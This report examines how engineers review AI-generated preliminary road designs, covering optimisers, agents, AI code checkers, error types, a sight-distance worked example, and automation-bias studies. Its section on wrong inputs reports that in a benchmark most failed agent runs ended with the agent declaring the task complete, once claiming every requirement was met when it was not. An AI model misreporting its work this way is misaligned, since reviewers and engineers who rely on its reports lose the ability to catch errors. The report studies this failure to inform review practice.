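# Human Review of AI-Generated Preliminary Road Designs: Automation Bias, Professional Sign-Off and Liability

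## Preliminary road design, the AI tools that produce it and the people who review it

Preliminary road design is the early stage of a road project, when engineers decide where the road will run, how it will rise and fall, how wide it will be and how it will meet other roads. Detailed construction plans build on these decisions. Software can now propose much of a preliminary design, but a licensed engineer must still review the proposal and take responsibility for it. The safety of the road therefore depends partly on how well people check work they did not do. Senior engineers have always faced this problem when checking junior engineers' drawings, but software changes how much of the working they can see.

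### What a preliminary design contains

Road designers split a road's geometry into horizontal and vertical alignments. The horizontal alignment is the series of straights and curves seen from above, and the vertical alignment, or profile, is the road's height along that line. *A bi-objective optimization framework for three-dimensional road alignment design* (2016) treats the finished route as one alignment laid over the other. A typical section is a slice across the road, with its lanes, shoulders, side slopes and clear zone (the strip beside the lanes that designers keep free of hazards). The layout covers junctions, ramps and access points.

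In Texas, the drawing that brings all this together is called the geometric schematic. According to *Preliminary engineering design for construction*, from the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT), the schematic stage should complete the preliminary geometric alignment, typical sections, pavement designs and bridge layouts. TxDOT's *Schematic Development* lists about thirty items that a schematic must contain at minimum, including the design speed and the present and forecast traffic of every roadway, the data for each curve, gradients, clearances over highways, the banking of curves, the offsets of roadside barriers, the limits of the land that the road will occupy, floodplain boundaries, and the locations of signals and freeway signs.

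Every Texas schematic must also carry the words "Not a Bidding Document", but it defines how much land the project needs and guides the detailed design, according to TxDOT's *4.4 Geometric Schematic Design*. If a designer moves the alignment after a public meeting or hearing, TxDOT may have to repeat the review and approval of the environmental document and hold further meetings. TxDOT estimates that a bridge becomes more economical than a retaining wall at a height of about 20 feet, so a profile that is a few feet too high can change the kind of structure that the state pays for. Land purchase, the moving of pipes and cables, and negotiations with railways all start from the schematic, and TxDOT's *6.2 Engineering Reviews* estimates that a railway agreement alone takes one to two years. Correcting an error on the schematic means redrawing a line, but correcting it two years later may require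 a second hearing and the purchase of more land.

### Optimisers, language-model agents and AI checkers

An optimiser is software that searches, by explicit calculation, for alignments that meet stated constraints at low cost. It needs a model of the ground, unit prices for moving earth and building structures, and the limits that the road must respect. The method is easiest to follow for the profile, once someone has fixed the horizontal line. Sadhukhan, Hare and Lucet (2025), in *A unified vertical alignment and earthwork model in road design*, build the profile from segments, and give the height of the road at distance *s* along each segment by a quadratic:

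*P*(*s*) = *a*₁ + *a*₂(*s* − *s*₀) + *a*₃(*s* − *s*₀)²

Here *s*₀ is the start of the segment and the solver chooses the three coefficients. The gradient at any point is *a*₂ + 2*a*₃(*s* − *s*₀), so a maximum gradient limits the coefficients. At each section of road the model uses the offset *u*, the height of the road minus the height of the ground. The contractor must dig where *u* is negative and fill where it is positive.

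Cost depends on volume, which grows faster than depth because the sides of a cutting slope outwards. On level ground, a cutting of depth *h* and base width *w*, whose sides run back *k* metres for each metre of height, has a cross-sectional area of *wh* + *kh*². With a 10-metre base and *k* = 2, the area is 12 square metres at a depth of 1 metre and 28 square metres at 2 metres. Earlier models approximated the sloping shape with a stack of rectangles. Sadhukhan and colleagues keep the quadratic in a convex form, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Their model also includes the cost of hauling each material between cuttings, embankments, borrow pits and waste pits.

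The horizontal alignment is harder to optimize than the vertical profile. *Optimizing horizontal alignment of roads in a specified corridor* (2015) uses two nested searches. The outer search proposes a horizontal alignment, and the inner search finds the cheapest vertical profile for it, whose cost becomes the alignment's score. Sadhukhan and colleagues point out that most methods that vary the whole alignment at once do not guarantee an optimal result. A reviewer can therefore confirm that a route from one of these methods meets its constraints, but has no way to confirm that it is the best one.

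Commercial optimisers deal with this by returning a choice of routes. In Quantm, a planning program made by Trimble, the planner enters zones to avoid, geometric limits, costs by type of ground, land costs and rules for crossing existing features. Trimble says the program generates millions of alignments and returns the best ones, 10 to 50 according to its help page (Trimble, 2023). Each comes with a plan, a profile, cross-sections and a chart of earthwork volumes and structure costs. This gives a reviewer a lot to check, and most of it is arithmetic that another engineer can repeat. The weak point is the input, because if the planner forgot to mark a wetland as a zone to avoid, the program may run the cheapest route through it and produce a cost chart that shows no sign of the mistake.

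A language-model agent works from instructions in ordinary language. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review of the field, describes the process. The language model drafts a sequence of steps and selects a tool for the next step, such as a traffic simulator or a calculation module. It then formats the input, runs the tool and uses the result to continue the sequence or compose an answer. A designer might ask for a 60 mph alignment between two points, and the agent would turn the request into commands for the design program. The arrangement is attractive because the program does the geometry, but the language model chooses the commands and often the numbers in them.

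These agents differ in how much they can do to a road model. Autodesk's *What's New in Civil 3D 2027* (2026) says the preview assistant in Civil 3D, a widely used design program, can select objects, query their properties and analyse or restyle them, and it warns users to double-check the responses. Cameron, in *OpenRoads Designer 2026 and the roads behind the summer of football*, presents the Copilot preview in a rival program from Bentley Systems as a source of step-by-step guidance, for instance on how to bank a curve. Moye, also writing for Bentley, describes a stronger version in the company's site-design program that modifies the model on command and gives citations for its outputs. Third-party connectors go further. *Civil 3D MCP* lets a chat model create, modify and delete elements of a Civil 3D project, and Glama's *Civil 3D MCP Server* lists tools for alignments, profiles and corridors.

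The reviewer of an agent's work sees the finished geometry and, if the designer kept it, the chat. Civil 3D 2027 has a tab for chat history. The language model generates its explanations as it generates any other text, and nothing ensures that they match the steps that produced the geometry, so they can't replace a calculation sheet. A log of the commands and values sent to the design program would be more useful to a reviewer, because another engineer could run them again. Repeating the prompt is a less reliable check. In IMAGINiT's *Autodesk Assistant Tech Preview*, a reseller's trial, the same prompt on the same drawing gave two different object counts.

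An AI checker compares a finished design with a standard and returns a list of apparent violations. Road software has long used fixed rules to check curve radii against tables of minimum values. Developers now hope to have an assistant compare a whole drawing with written standards and regulations. Autodesk has described a future use of its assistant in which a designer would ask it to analyse the open model, highlight the areas that break a slope tolerance and suggest repairs. Moye reports that Bentley also plans automated compliance checks. A modest form may already exist, since Symetri's *What's New in Civil 3D 2027*, a reseller's guide, lists checking a drawing against a standards file as a use of the current preview. In this family of programs, though, a standards file normally governs things like layer names and text styles, so a drawing can comply with it even if the road has a dangerous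 bend.

The reviewer sees only a checker's list of flags. An empty list may mean that the design complies or that the checker never tested the feature that is wrong, and the list looks the same in either case.

### One design and its reviewers

When an optimiser proposes the line and profile of a two-lane bypass, the designer who ran the program is the first to check whether the inputs were right and whether the route makes sense on the ground. Agencies want the basis of the design in writing. The North Texas Tollway Authority's *Schematic Geometric Design* (2025) requires the designer to document the source of each design criterion, down to the page or table number. That rule predates language models, but it is useful for checking their output because a reviewer needs to catch plausible numbers that have no source.

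The design then goes to a checker in the same firm, usually another engineer, who compares the drawings with the criteria, follows the calculations and marks what looks wrong. Firms differ in how far the checker goes. The checker may follow the existing calculations line by line or do an independent check, which means recalculating or redesigning from the source data without starting from the answer under review. An independent check takes far more time. In Florida, the people responsible for the design and the plans are also responsible for quality control, according to FDOT's *110 Initial Engineering Design Process* (2021), so the state's own review supplements the firm's checking rather than replacing it.

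The engineer of record is the licensed engineer whose name and seal are on the design. In Florida, this engineer also sets the design controls at the start, including the design speed, design vehicle and traffic volumes, and is therefore responsible for the values that an optimiser would take as given. Licensing law requires the engineer who seals a design to have been in responsible charge of it, meaning that they directly controlled and personally supervised the work. If someone is later injured on the road, a court will judge the engineer by the standard of care, which is the skill and diligence that a competent engineer would ordinarily use in the same circumstances.

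The road agency then reviews the schematic. In Texas a district team from several disciplines must do this, and TxDOT's *4.4.14 Geometric Schematic Layout Development* suggests including specialists in drainage, environment, land and utilities, structures, survey and traffic, as well as the design office. Each reviewer looks mainly at one part of the design, so the drainage engineer checks culverts and flood levels and the structures engineer checks clearances. Their comments go into a quality-control checklist, and someone must address each one. The tollway authority's reviewers receive CAD files, design criteria, traffic data, cross-sections, a drainage report and a cost estimate. NTTA's *Schematic Review Process* (2025) provides for an appeal to the agency's design manager when the designer and reviewer cannot agree.

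The schematic review matters more than its early place in the schedule suggests, because later reviews may not catch what it misses. TxDOT recommends a full multi-disciplinary review when the plans are 60% complete and again at 90 or 95%. But for typical sections and geometry, it asks the reviewers of the plans to verify "previous approval", which means checking that the schematic reviewer approved them. Districts may ask for more in their own checklists, and a good reviewer will check the design itself anyway.

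Many projects never have a road safety audit, but when the agency appoints an auditor, that person comes from outside the design team and normally works with colleagues from other specialisms. The auditor mainly examines how drivers, cyclists and pedestrians are likely to use the road and where they are likely to be hurt, rather than whether the design complies with standards. For example, a bend can meet the minimum radius and still surprise a driver after two miles of straight road. The auditor reports such problems but does not approve the design, and the agency or the designer decides how to respond.

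### Automation bias and its relatives

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a reviewer shows automation bias if they read in the optimiser's summary that every curve suits the design speed and so never open the profile.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes a commission error by accepting a wrong automated output despite available contrary evidence. For example, the software's profile leaves 16 feet 6 inches under an existing bridge, and the reviewer approves it although the survey sheet in the same package shows the bridge a foot lower. A reviewer makes an omission error by missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, an AI checker lists no faults at the junction where a side road meets the bypass, and the reviewer relies on that result and misses a retaining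 wall that hides oncoming traffic from drivers who are pulling out. TxDOT tells its designers to check sight distance at such walls. Optimisers and agents supply an answer, which mostly creates a risk of commission errors, while checkers supply a list of faults, which creates a risk of omission errors as well.

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. For example, a reviewer who used to recalculate every crest might stop doing so after thirty sound profiles from the same optimiser. The term implies a criticism that is not always fair, because reviewers have limited time and it is sensible to spend less of it checking a tool with a good record. Reduced checking becomes complacency when it falls below the level justified by the tool's reliability and the consequences of an error. In road design, nobody knows precisely what that level is.

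Automation bias differs from both carelessness and anchoring. A careless reviewer misses errors regardless of who or what made them, whereas automation bias can affect a diligent reviewer who spends the effort saved by using the tool on another part of the drawing. Anchoring is the influence of a first answer on later judgement, and a colleague's draft can cause it as well as a tool's output. An engineer who sees a 900-metre radius on a respected colleague's plan will tend to think of radii near 900 metres.

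An experiment could separate ordinary lapses, the effect of starting from someone else's draft, and the effect of being told that software produced it. Researchers would give three groups of engineers the same design with ten seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed there for the test. The first group would work out its own answer from the survey and the criteria before opening the design. The second would review the design under a colleague's name, and the third would review it as the output of software. Suppose the groups found eight, six and five errors respectively, to use invented figures. The two errors the first group missed would be ordinary lapses or simply hard to see. The drop from eight to six would be the effect of starting from someone else's draft, including anchoring. Only the drop from six to five would be due to the design being presented as software output. That last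 difference could be reversed among engineers who distrust software more than they distrust one another.

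## Tests and deployments: which errors reach the reviewer

The seeded errors in an experiment need to resemble the ones that design software makes. Firms and agencies that use such software describe their experience but usually don't count its mistakes. Researchers do count mistakes, but mostly for bridges, buildings, barriers and traffic signs, so their results apply to road alignment only by analogy.

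### Twenty routes in Brazil and a report checker in India

The Brazilian firm Modera Engenharia used an optimiser to study a new road to Serra Negra, a tourist town in the hills of Pernambuco. The study was conceptual, and its figures compare modelled routes. According to Autodesk, whose program InfraWorks ran the search, Modera had previously compared at most three alignments per study. This time its engineers barred routes from crossing protected areas and water resources, marked built-up areas as places to avoid, and set limits on design speed, curve radius and gradient. They then noticed that rerunning the program with the same endpoints and constraints could produce a different route, so they kept running it until they had 20 routes.

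Estimated construction costs for the routes ranged from $11.7 million to $23.5 million, and estimated emissions from 6,900 to 12,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Under its old method, Modera would probably have chosen Alternative 2, the cheapest. Alternative 20 ranked first in the firm's assessment because it cost only $93,000 (0.8%) more and had about 18% lower emissions. Cost estimates at this stage are not nearly accurate enough to detect a 0.8% difference, so a reviewer should treat the two routes as equal in cost.

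The variation between runs matters more to a reviewer than the carbon saving. A designer who ran the program once could have received a route at twice the lowest cost, with a report that looked just as finished. If Modera numbered the routes in the order they appeared, a team that stopped after nineteen routes would have missed the winning route. Autodesk does not explain the variation, but Sadhukhan and colleagues note that most academic methods for optimising line and profile together are nondeterministic, so the same inputs can lead to different answers. A reviewer could usefully ask the designer how many times they ran the search and what they did with the other results.

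Modera also used AI to help write scripts that take quantities from the InfraWorks reports and calculate emissions and earthwork balance. The scripts apply fixed rules, so another engineer can check them. Autodesk says they cut data processing and analysis from about 20 hours to under 30 minutes, but it reports no test of their accuracy. A wrong emission factor in a script would distort the emissions estimates for all 20 routes, so no single route would stand out.

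The National Highways Authority of India (NHAI) uses AI at the checking stage. Its Technical Schedule Analyzer reviews two schedules in the detailed project report that define a highway project's physical scope. It flags findings by severity and scores the schedules for completeness. The Indian Express (2026) quotes the authority's chairman, Santosh Kumar Yadav, as saying the tool is needed because a project of 2,000 crore rupees always runs into variations of 200 to 300 crore, or 10 to 15%. He says staff can now upload a report, and the system will check it against the Indian Roads Congress codes, ministry standards and policy circulars and find its errors.

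The newspaper gives no accuracy figures to support the chairman's claim. It does give usage figures for a separate chat assistant, Margsarthi, which went live on April 18, 2026 and had received over 50,000 queries from around 1,100 users by mid-June. Officials evidently find it convenient, but heavy use doesn't show that its answers are right. To show that the schedule checker works, NHAI would need to publish its detection rate on reports with known errors, along with its false alarms. The completeness score is a poor substitute because a schedule can have every item filled in and still give the wrong length for a bridge.

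NHAI also plans to give consultants and contractors access to its AI system. If consultants run the checker before they submit a report, they will correct whatever it flags. The errors that reach NHAI's reviewers will be the ones the checker can't find, so running it again will produce a clean result.

### Five kinds of error

The table below sorts the errors into five rough kinds and matches each to the tools most likely to make it. The matching is a judgement based on how the tools work and on the tests in the rest of this section, not a count from real road projects.

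| Error | Tools most likely to make it | What a reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | Optimisers, and agents that move files between programs | The drawing looks normal; the error appears on comparison with the survey or source file |
| A constraint nobody stated | Optimisers and fixed-rule checkers | Nothing in the output; the reviewer has to know what is missing |
| An invented, incomplete or outdated clause | Language models that answer from memory or from retrieved passages | A plausible citation; the error appears when the reviewer opens the current standard |
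| Inconsistent dimensions | Language-model agents that write numbers themselves | Contradictions on the sheets, for a reviewer who compares or recalculates them |
| A compliant design that is wrong for the site | All of them | Often nothing on the sheets; the reviewer needs local knowledge or a site visit |

### Wrong inputs and lost files

An optimiser cannot correct errors in its input data. If the ground model shows soil where the hill is rock, the optimiser will find the best profile for a hill of soil, perhaps with a deep cutting where a contractor would want the road to climb. A convex model like that of Sadhukhan and colleagues guarantees that no cheaper profile exists, but only for the prices and materials in the input data.

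Agents create further input errors when they carry a design from one program to another. Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *EngiWorld*, built 1,301 tasks in 26 professional engineering programs and ran seven AI models on 306 of them. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 out of 100. The AI models did much worse on tasks that required several programs, succeeding in only 6 of 168 attempts. In one failure, importing a drawing-exchange file lost the engineering model's scale. In another, a table of circuit-board parameters had the wrong column name, so the next program could not use it.

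Four of these tasks also had a second version, which let the agents choose their own software and order of work. All 28 runs with the prescribed handoffs failed, while 13 of the 28 runs without them succeeded. Part of that gain may come from easier marking, because marking in the second version covers only the final design, but the result suggests that the models could often do the engineering and failed at the handoffs.

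A preliminary road design goes through similar transfers between survey, alignment, drainage and cost programs. A gross loss of scale is easy to notice because the road no longer fits the map, but small unit errors are harder to see. The US survey foot and the international foot differ by two parts in a million, which is too small to notice in any single dimension but moves a point with a coordinate of 3 million feet by 6 feet. The alignment keeps its shape but is in the wrong place relative to a property line.

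An agent's own report is weak protection against such errors. Gao and colleagues found that 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs and 74% of Claude Opus 5's ended with the agent declaring the task complete. In one case the agent reported that every requirement was met, although a mounting hole did not match its circuit board. Several weaker models more often ran out of turns and left work that was plainly unfinished. Better models may therefore fail less often, but in ways that are harder for a reviewer to notice. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that could fail less often on these tasks.

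### Clauses that are invented, incomplete or out of date

Autodesk's *Experimenting with AI-assisted Road Design Check options* (2026) describes three ways to check the curves in a road drawing against a standard. In the first, an engineer enters the standard's limits in a structured file, and AI helps write the code that applies them. The same drawing always gives the same result, and each result can be traced to a rule. But someone must convert the standard by hand and update the file when the standard changes.

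The second method uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software indexes the standard's PDF, retrieves the passages that seem relevant to a query and passes them to a language model. The third method adds a written evaluation procedure to keep the form of the findings consistent. Either method can return different results for the same query, and Autodesk warns that their citations may be incomplete, misquoted or incorrect. It recommends that a qualified reviewer confirm or override every finding, and gives no error rates for any of the three methods.

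Tables are a particular weakness for automated checkers because indexing software cuts a document into chunks, which can separate a column of numbers from its heading. On a road with a design speed of 100 km/h, a common minimum radius is about 437 metres if the banking may not exceed 6%, and about 394 metres if it may reach 8%. A checker that reads the 8% column by mistake will pass a 400-metre curve on a road limited to 6%. Its report will still cite the correct table and standard, so a reviewer will find the mistake only by opening the table and reading the column heading.

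More careful retrieval reduces these problems. In *GEMS-RAG*, Azad, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system for the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), the American standard for signs, signals and road markings. The system keeps the manual's section structure, extracts figures and tables separately, and labels passages by authority, from mandatory standards to explanatory support. After the model answers, the system looks up each section, figure and table it cites and rejects any that does not exist. This should remove invented clause numbers, but a real clause might still not support the answer that cites it.

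Claude Fable 5, the best of twelve models, earned full credit on 80% of 150 questions with this system. It did better on questions about tables (90%) than on questions about text alone (75%), so the damage that chunking does to tables can probably be fixed. Most of the lost points came from omitted definitions, exceptions, quantities, thresholds or citations. Azad and colleagues distinguish these omissions from fundamentally wrong conclusions, but the distinction matters less to a designer, because an answer that omits the one exception that applies to the site will lead to the wrong design. The percentages should be treated with some caution because another language model, GPT-5.6, did most of the grading, and people checked only the grades in which it had low confidence.

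Outdated clauses have a different cause, which is that a standard may be revised after a model has learned it. The model can go on repeating the earlier text until someone retrains it or supplies the new text. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Customized Generative AI Agent for Transportation Engineering Practice*, further trained six models on federal transport documents, including the 2023 text of the MUTCD. Azad and colleagues used a 2025 revision of the same edition.

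Chen and colleagues scored their models with BLEU-4 and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. These are poor measures of engineering accuracy. "At least 5 feet" and "at least 7 feet" share most of their words, so an answer with the wrong clearance can score almost as well as the correct one.

### Numbers that do not agree

A language model that chooses engineering dimensions without a calculation tool can get them badly wrong. In *A Lightweight Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Concrete Barrier Design*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked three DeepSeek models to design 60 highway barriers. They counted a design as a success if its resistance was between 1.4 and 1.6 times the crash force it had to withstand. They chose that range themselves, based on nine real designs with an average ratio of 1.49. The models succeeded in 4, 7 and 5 of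 the 60 cases, and the largest model did not do best.

The researchers then put the smallest model in a loop with a calculation program. The model proposes dimensions and reinforcement, and ordinary code extracts the values and checks that they are within allowed limits. The program then calculates the barrier's resistance. If the resistance is outside the target range, the system sends a second agent the amount by which it missed, and that agent adjusts the design for another calculation. The loop succeeded in 59 of the 60 cases. When the researchers repeated a single design 50 times, the model succeeded twice on its own and 49 times in the loop.

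Not all of these failures were dangerous, as at least some of the designs were far stronger than necessary. In the repeated test, the unaided model's designs had an average resistance of about 1,500 kilonewtons against a crash force of about 240. The comparison also favours the loop, which could calculate and try again, unlike the models on their own. Even so, it supports leaving calculation to a conventional program.

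The loop depends on the program having the right equations. Wang and colleagues recalculated three representative designs with a separate script, but the script used the same two equations as the original program, so the check was not fully independent. It could reveal arithmetic errors but not a wrong choice of equation.

Newer models read drawings very well but still miscalculate. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on bridge and tunnel drawings from real projects. GPT-6 Astra answered 93% of questions about single sheets correctly and scored 91 out of 100 when it redrew printed pages as CAD files. The benchmark also included 19 design tasks in which the model had to adapt an existing sheet to new dimensions, such as widening an approach slab from 325 to 350 centimetres. GPT-6 Astra got 48% of the changed values right, and GPT-6.1 Sol got 49%.

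Both models removed more than 80% of the outdated values. They mostly identified what the change affected but made errors in working out the new values. In one task that lengthened a reinforcing bar in a bridge abutment cap, GPT-6 Astra gave another bar a length of 7,902 millimetres instead of 8,712 and left a third bar unchanged, which made every total in the schedule wrong. Both models would have had a higher overall page score on the benchmark if they had returned the old sheet unchanged.

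Nineteen tasks are a small sample, and a bridge schedule probably has more linked numbers than a preliminary road plan. But road plans have linked numbers too. If a designer moves the point where two straights would meet, the curve between them starts and ends somewhere else, the distance markers beyond it shift, and every profile level and culvert that refers to those markers needs an update. A reviewer can catch a missed update by following one value from the plan through the profile, the cross-sections and the quantities.

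Other inconsistencies do not show on a printed drawing. CAD users put each type of object on a named layer so that they can select or edit all objects of that type together. GPT-6 Astra scored only about 60 out of 100 when Zheng and colleagues required lines to be both in the right place and on the right layer. On a road project, a barrier on the layer for lane markings would still print correctly. But a program that measures barriers by layer would leave it out of the cost estimate, and a reviewer working from a PDF could not see the mistake.

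Redundant numbers can help a reviewer find errors. *Chat2SPaT* (2025), which presents a tool for turning descriptions of traffic-signal plans into structured data, describes "overthinking errors". For example, a model given the start and end times of a signal phase might also calculate its duration, unprompted, and could get it wrong. Simple code can find that contradiction by subtracting the start time from the end time, but it can't find a misread start time if the end time and duration agree with it.

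A log of the agent's commands would help a reviewer trace such errors to their source. Li, Dong and Shao's *DrafterBench* (2025) records the operations a model calls in each of its 1,920 drawing-revision tasks.

### Errors that an AI checker misses

An AI checker might find some of these errors before a person opens the file. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tested this on drawings and documents from public construction projects in which experts had planted mistakes. One group of tasks concerned callouts, the short labels that a line connects to an object on the drawing. The AI agents scored 100% when the wording alone revealed the mistake, but 5% when they had to follow the line to see what the label pointed at.

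This is partly because the agents converted pages to plain text in 77% of runs, which keeps a label's words and discards its position. But they also failed to connect labels to objects when they looked at images of the pages. On a road plan, the equivalent error would be a correctly worded guardrail note whose line points to a fence.

The callout group had only 14 tasks, two of them with mistakes visible in the text. Three of the four researchers work for Nomic, which makes the document tools that the benchmark compares with standard ones. Even so, they report that the tools slightly lowered scores on callouts, while raising them on tasks that depended on finding the right page.

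The models in that test date from early 2026 or before, and Zheng and colleagues' results show that newer models read drawings far better. But the two tests require different skills. Zheng and colleagues' questions directed the model to a particular object or value, while a checker has to search a whole sheet without knowing whether it contains a mistake. A high score on directed questions does not show that a model can do this.

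Checkers also flag correct work. When Mankodiya and colleagues had agents compare contractors' submissions with the drawings and specifications, the best score was 23 out of 100 and false alarms were common. Each false alarm takes a reviewer time to check, and when there are many, the reviewer can miss a real error among them.

### Correct designs in the wrong place

Some errors break no written rule. Kittelson & Associates, an American transport consultancy, gives the example of a county that uses four kinds of kerb, where an AI tool could select the wrong one for a project. It also describes choices that no single rule settles, such as whether to use a flatter curve, which may encourage higher speeds. Kittelson was writing about final design and drew on its engineers' experience, not a count of errors. The problem is probably worse in preliminary design, where more decisions are still to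 be made. For example, a junction can meet every spacing rule but stand on ground that the maintenance crew knows floods most springs, even though the flood map doesn't show it.

Exam results are a poor guide to this kind of judgement. Dan Reynolds, who leads AI work at the engineering firm Walter P Moore, told the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) that a model his firm tested on the Principles and Practice of Engineering exam was about 70% accurate, which he compared to a graduate engineer. ASCE's article does not identify the model, the branch of engineering or the number of questions, so nobody can repeat the test. Exam candidates are also given the relevant facts, which a road designer has to find.

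Reynolds argues that when a model improves to being right 98% of the time, the remaining 2% becomes harder to identify and correct. Kittelson agrees and adds that spot-checking may not catch such mistakes. For example, suppose a preliminary design contains 200 values, four of them wrong, and a reviewer checks 20 at random. There is about a 65% chance that all 20 are correct, in which case the reviewer has good evidence that the design is mostly right but no warning of the four errors. A reviewer who knows which values could hurt someone if wrong will do better to concentrate on those than to sample at random.

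### A bend that passes the radius check

A single bend can show how a dangerous design gets through a correct check. Take a road with a design speed of 100 km/h. American practice has long used the friction, reaction and braking values below, though on a real project the agency's current manual governs. The minimum radius in metres is

*R* = *V*² / (127(*e* + *f*))

where *V* is the speed in km/h, *e* is the banking, or superelevation, as a fraction, and *f* is the side friction factor. The 127 combines gravity with the conversion of units. With 6% banking and a friction factor of 0.12, the minimum is 10,000 / (127 × 0.18), or about 437 metres. A curve of 440 metres passes.

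The driver also has to see far enough ahead to stop. At 100 km/h a car covers about 69 metres during a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, and braking at 3.4 metres per second squared takes about another 114. Design tables round the total up to a stopping sight distance of 185 metres. On a bend, the driver's line of sight cuts across the inside of the curve, so that area must be clear. For a bend longer than the sight distance *S*, the clear offset needed at its middle is

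*M* = *R*(1 − cos(28.65*S*/*R*))

with the angle in degrees and both *R* and *M* measured from the centreline of the inside lane. The angle is half of the arc that the sight distance covers. With *R* at 440 metres and *S* at 185, it is about 12 degrees and the offset is about 9.7 metres.

If the designer puts a concrete barrier 3 metres from that centreline, as might happen on a road with a narrow shoulder, solving the same formula for *S* gives a sight distance of about 103 metres, enough for a speed just under 70 km/h. A driver who comes round the bend at 100 km/h and sees a stopped car 103 metres ahead will travel 69 metres before the brakes take effect and, under the same braking assumption, hit the car at about 84 km/h. To restore the full sight distance without moving the barrier, the designer would need a radius of about 1,430 metres, more than three times the radius that passed.

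The sample check that Autodesk published compares curve radii with a standard, so it would pass this bend, whose radius complies. An optimiser without a sight-distance constraint could easily produce the same bend, because a tighter curve often follows the ground more closely and saves earthwork, which pushes the cheapest solution towards the minimum radius. The bend breaks a standard sight-distance rule that neither program includes.

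Barrier height also affects sight distance. Designers usually assume that the driver's eye is 1.08 metres above the road and the object is 0.60 metres high, so on a level bend the line of sight is about 0.84 metres high at its midpoint. The barriers in Wang and colleagues' test ranged from 0.69 metres, which would leave the view open, to 1.16 metres, which would block it, depending on the crash level they had to meet. A structures engineer who specifies a taller barrier to hold heavy trucks can therefore block the driver's view without changing the road's alignment. The radius is on the alignment sheet, the offset on the typical section and the height on the barrier detail. Three specialists can each approve their own sheet, and the error will remain unless one of them checks the three numbers together.

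## Laboratory experiments on automation bias

The file for that bend contains every number a reviewer needs to find the fault. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied whether people use such evidence once a machine has given them an answer. Researchers first tested pilots, and later doctors, military cadets and people who check figures online. None of these experiments tested road engineers, and most participants had seconds or minutes to make a decision, while a reviewer of a schematic design can take days.

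### Pilots in flight simulators

Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues named automation bias and divided it into omission and commission errors (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*). In their cockpit experiments, published in 1998, pilots in high-fidelity simulators followed wrong automated recommendations even when other evidence and their own earlier assessments contradicted them. Some pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert after saying beforehand that they would not.

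This account comes from Stein's (2026) conference paper on nuclear regulation, *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*. He does not give the number of pilots or the share who complied, so his account shows that people can misjudge their own behaviour but not how often they do. It is a reason to be cautious when engineers say they always check the profile themselves.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a study of accountability in 2000. According to Stein, participants who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but merely complying with a procedure did not have the same effect. Teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag.

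Medical researchers found a similar effect. In a 2003 experiment by Tsai and colleagues, which Stein also summarises, hospital residents read electrocardiograms with help from a computer. When the researchers deliberately made the computer's interpretation wrong, the residents' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. Across several such studies, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after consulting a decision aid.

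### Radiologists and a simulated AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported a much larger effect in a test of 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a BI-RADS category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

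| Readers | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but still got fewer than half of the ratings right. Dratsch said in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* that the effect on highly experienced radiologists surprised him. The inexperienced readers were also more willing to follow the AI when its rating was too serious, scoring 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, against 2.4 and 1.2 for the other groups.

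The radiologists always had a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and these figures do not show how large the harm was. For example, a radiologist who would have rated 60% of the images correctly alone could have gained 20 points when the suggestions were right and lost 40 when they were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated, so the figures do not carry over directly to practice.

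An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, also from 2023, did include a baseline. Clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written hospital cases. Stein reports that accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the clinicians were right 61.7% of the time with the biased AI and 63.9% when its predictions came with explanations. That difference was not statistically significant, so there is little reason to expect an explanation beside a proposed road alignment to protect the reviewer.

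### Physicians who had trained in using AI

The people in these experiments might have done better if they had known more about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically.

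Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical sources. Half got the model's unmodified recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps, without knowing which group each participant was in.

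The group with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

The average understates the effect of a faulty recommendation because the second group also received three sound ones. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the whole loss came from the other three and would be about 28 points per case. The average also includes participants who did not look at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

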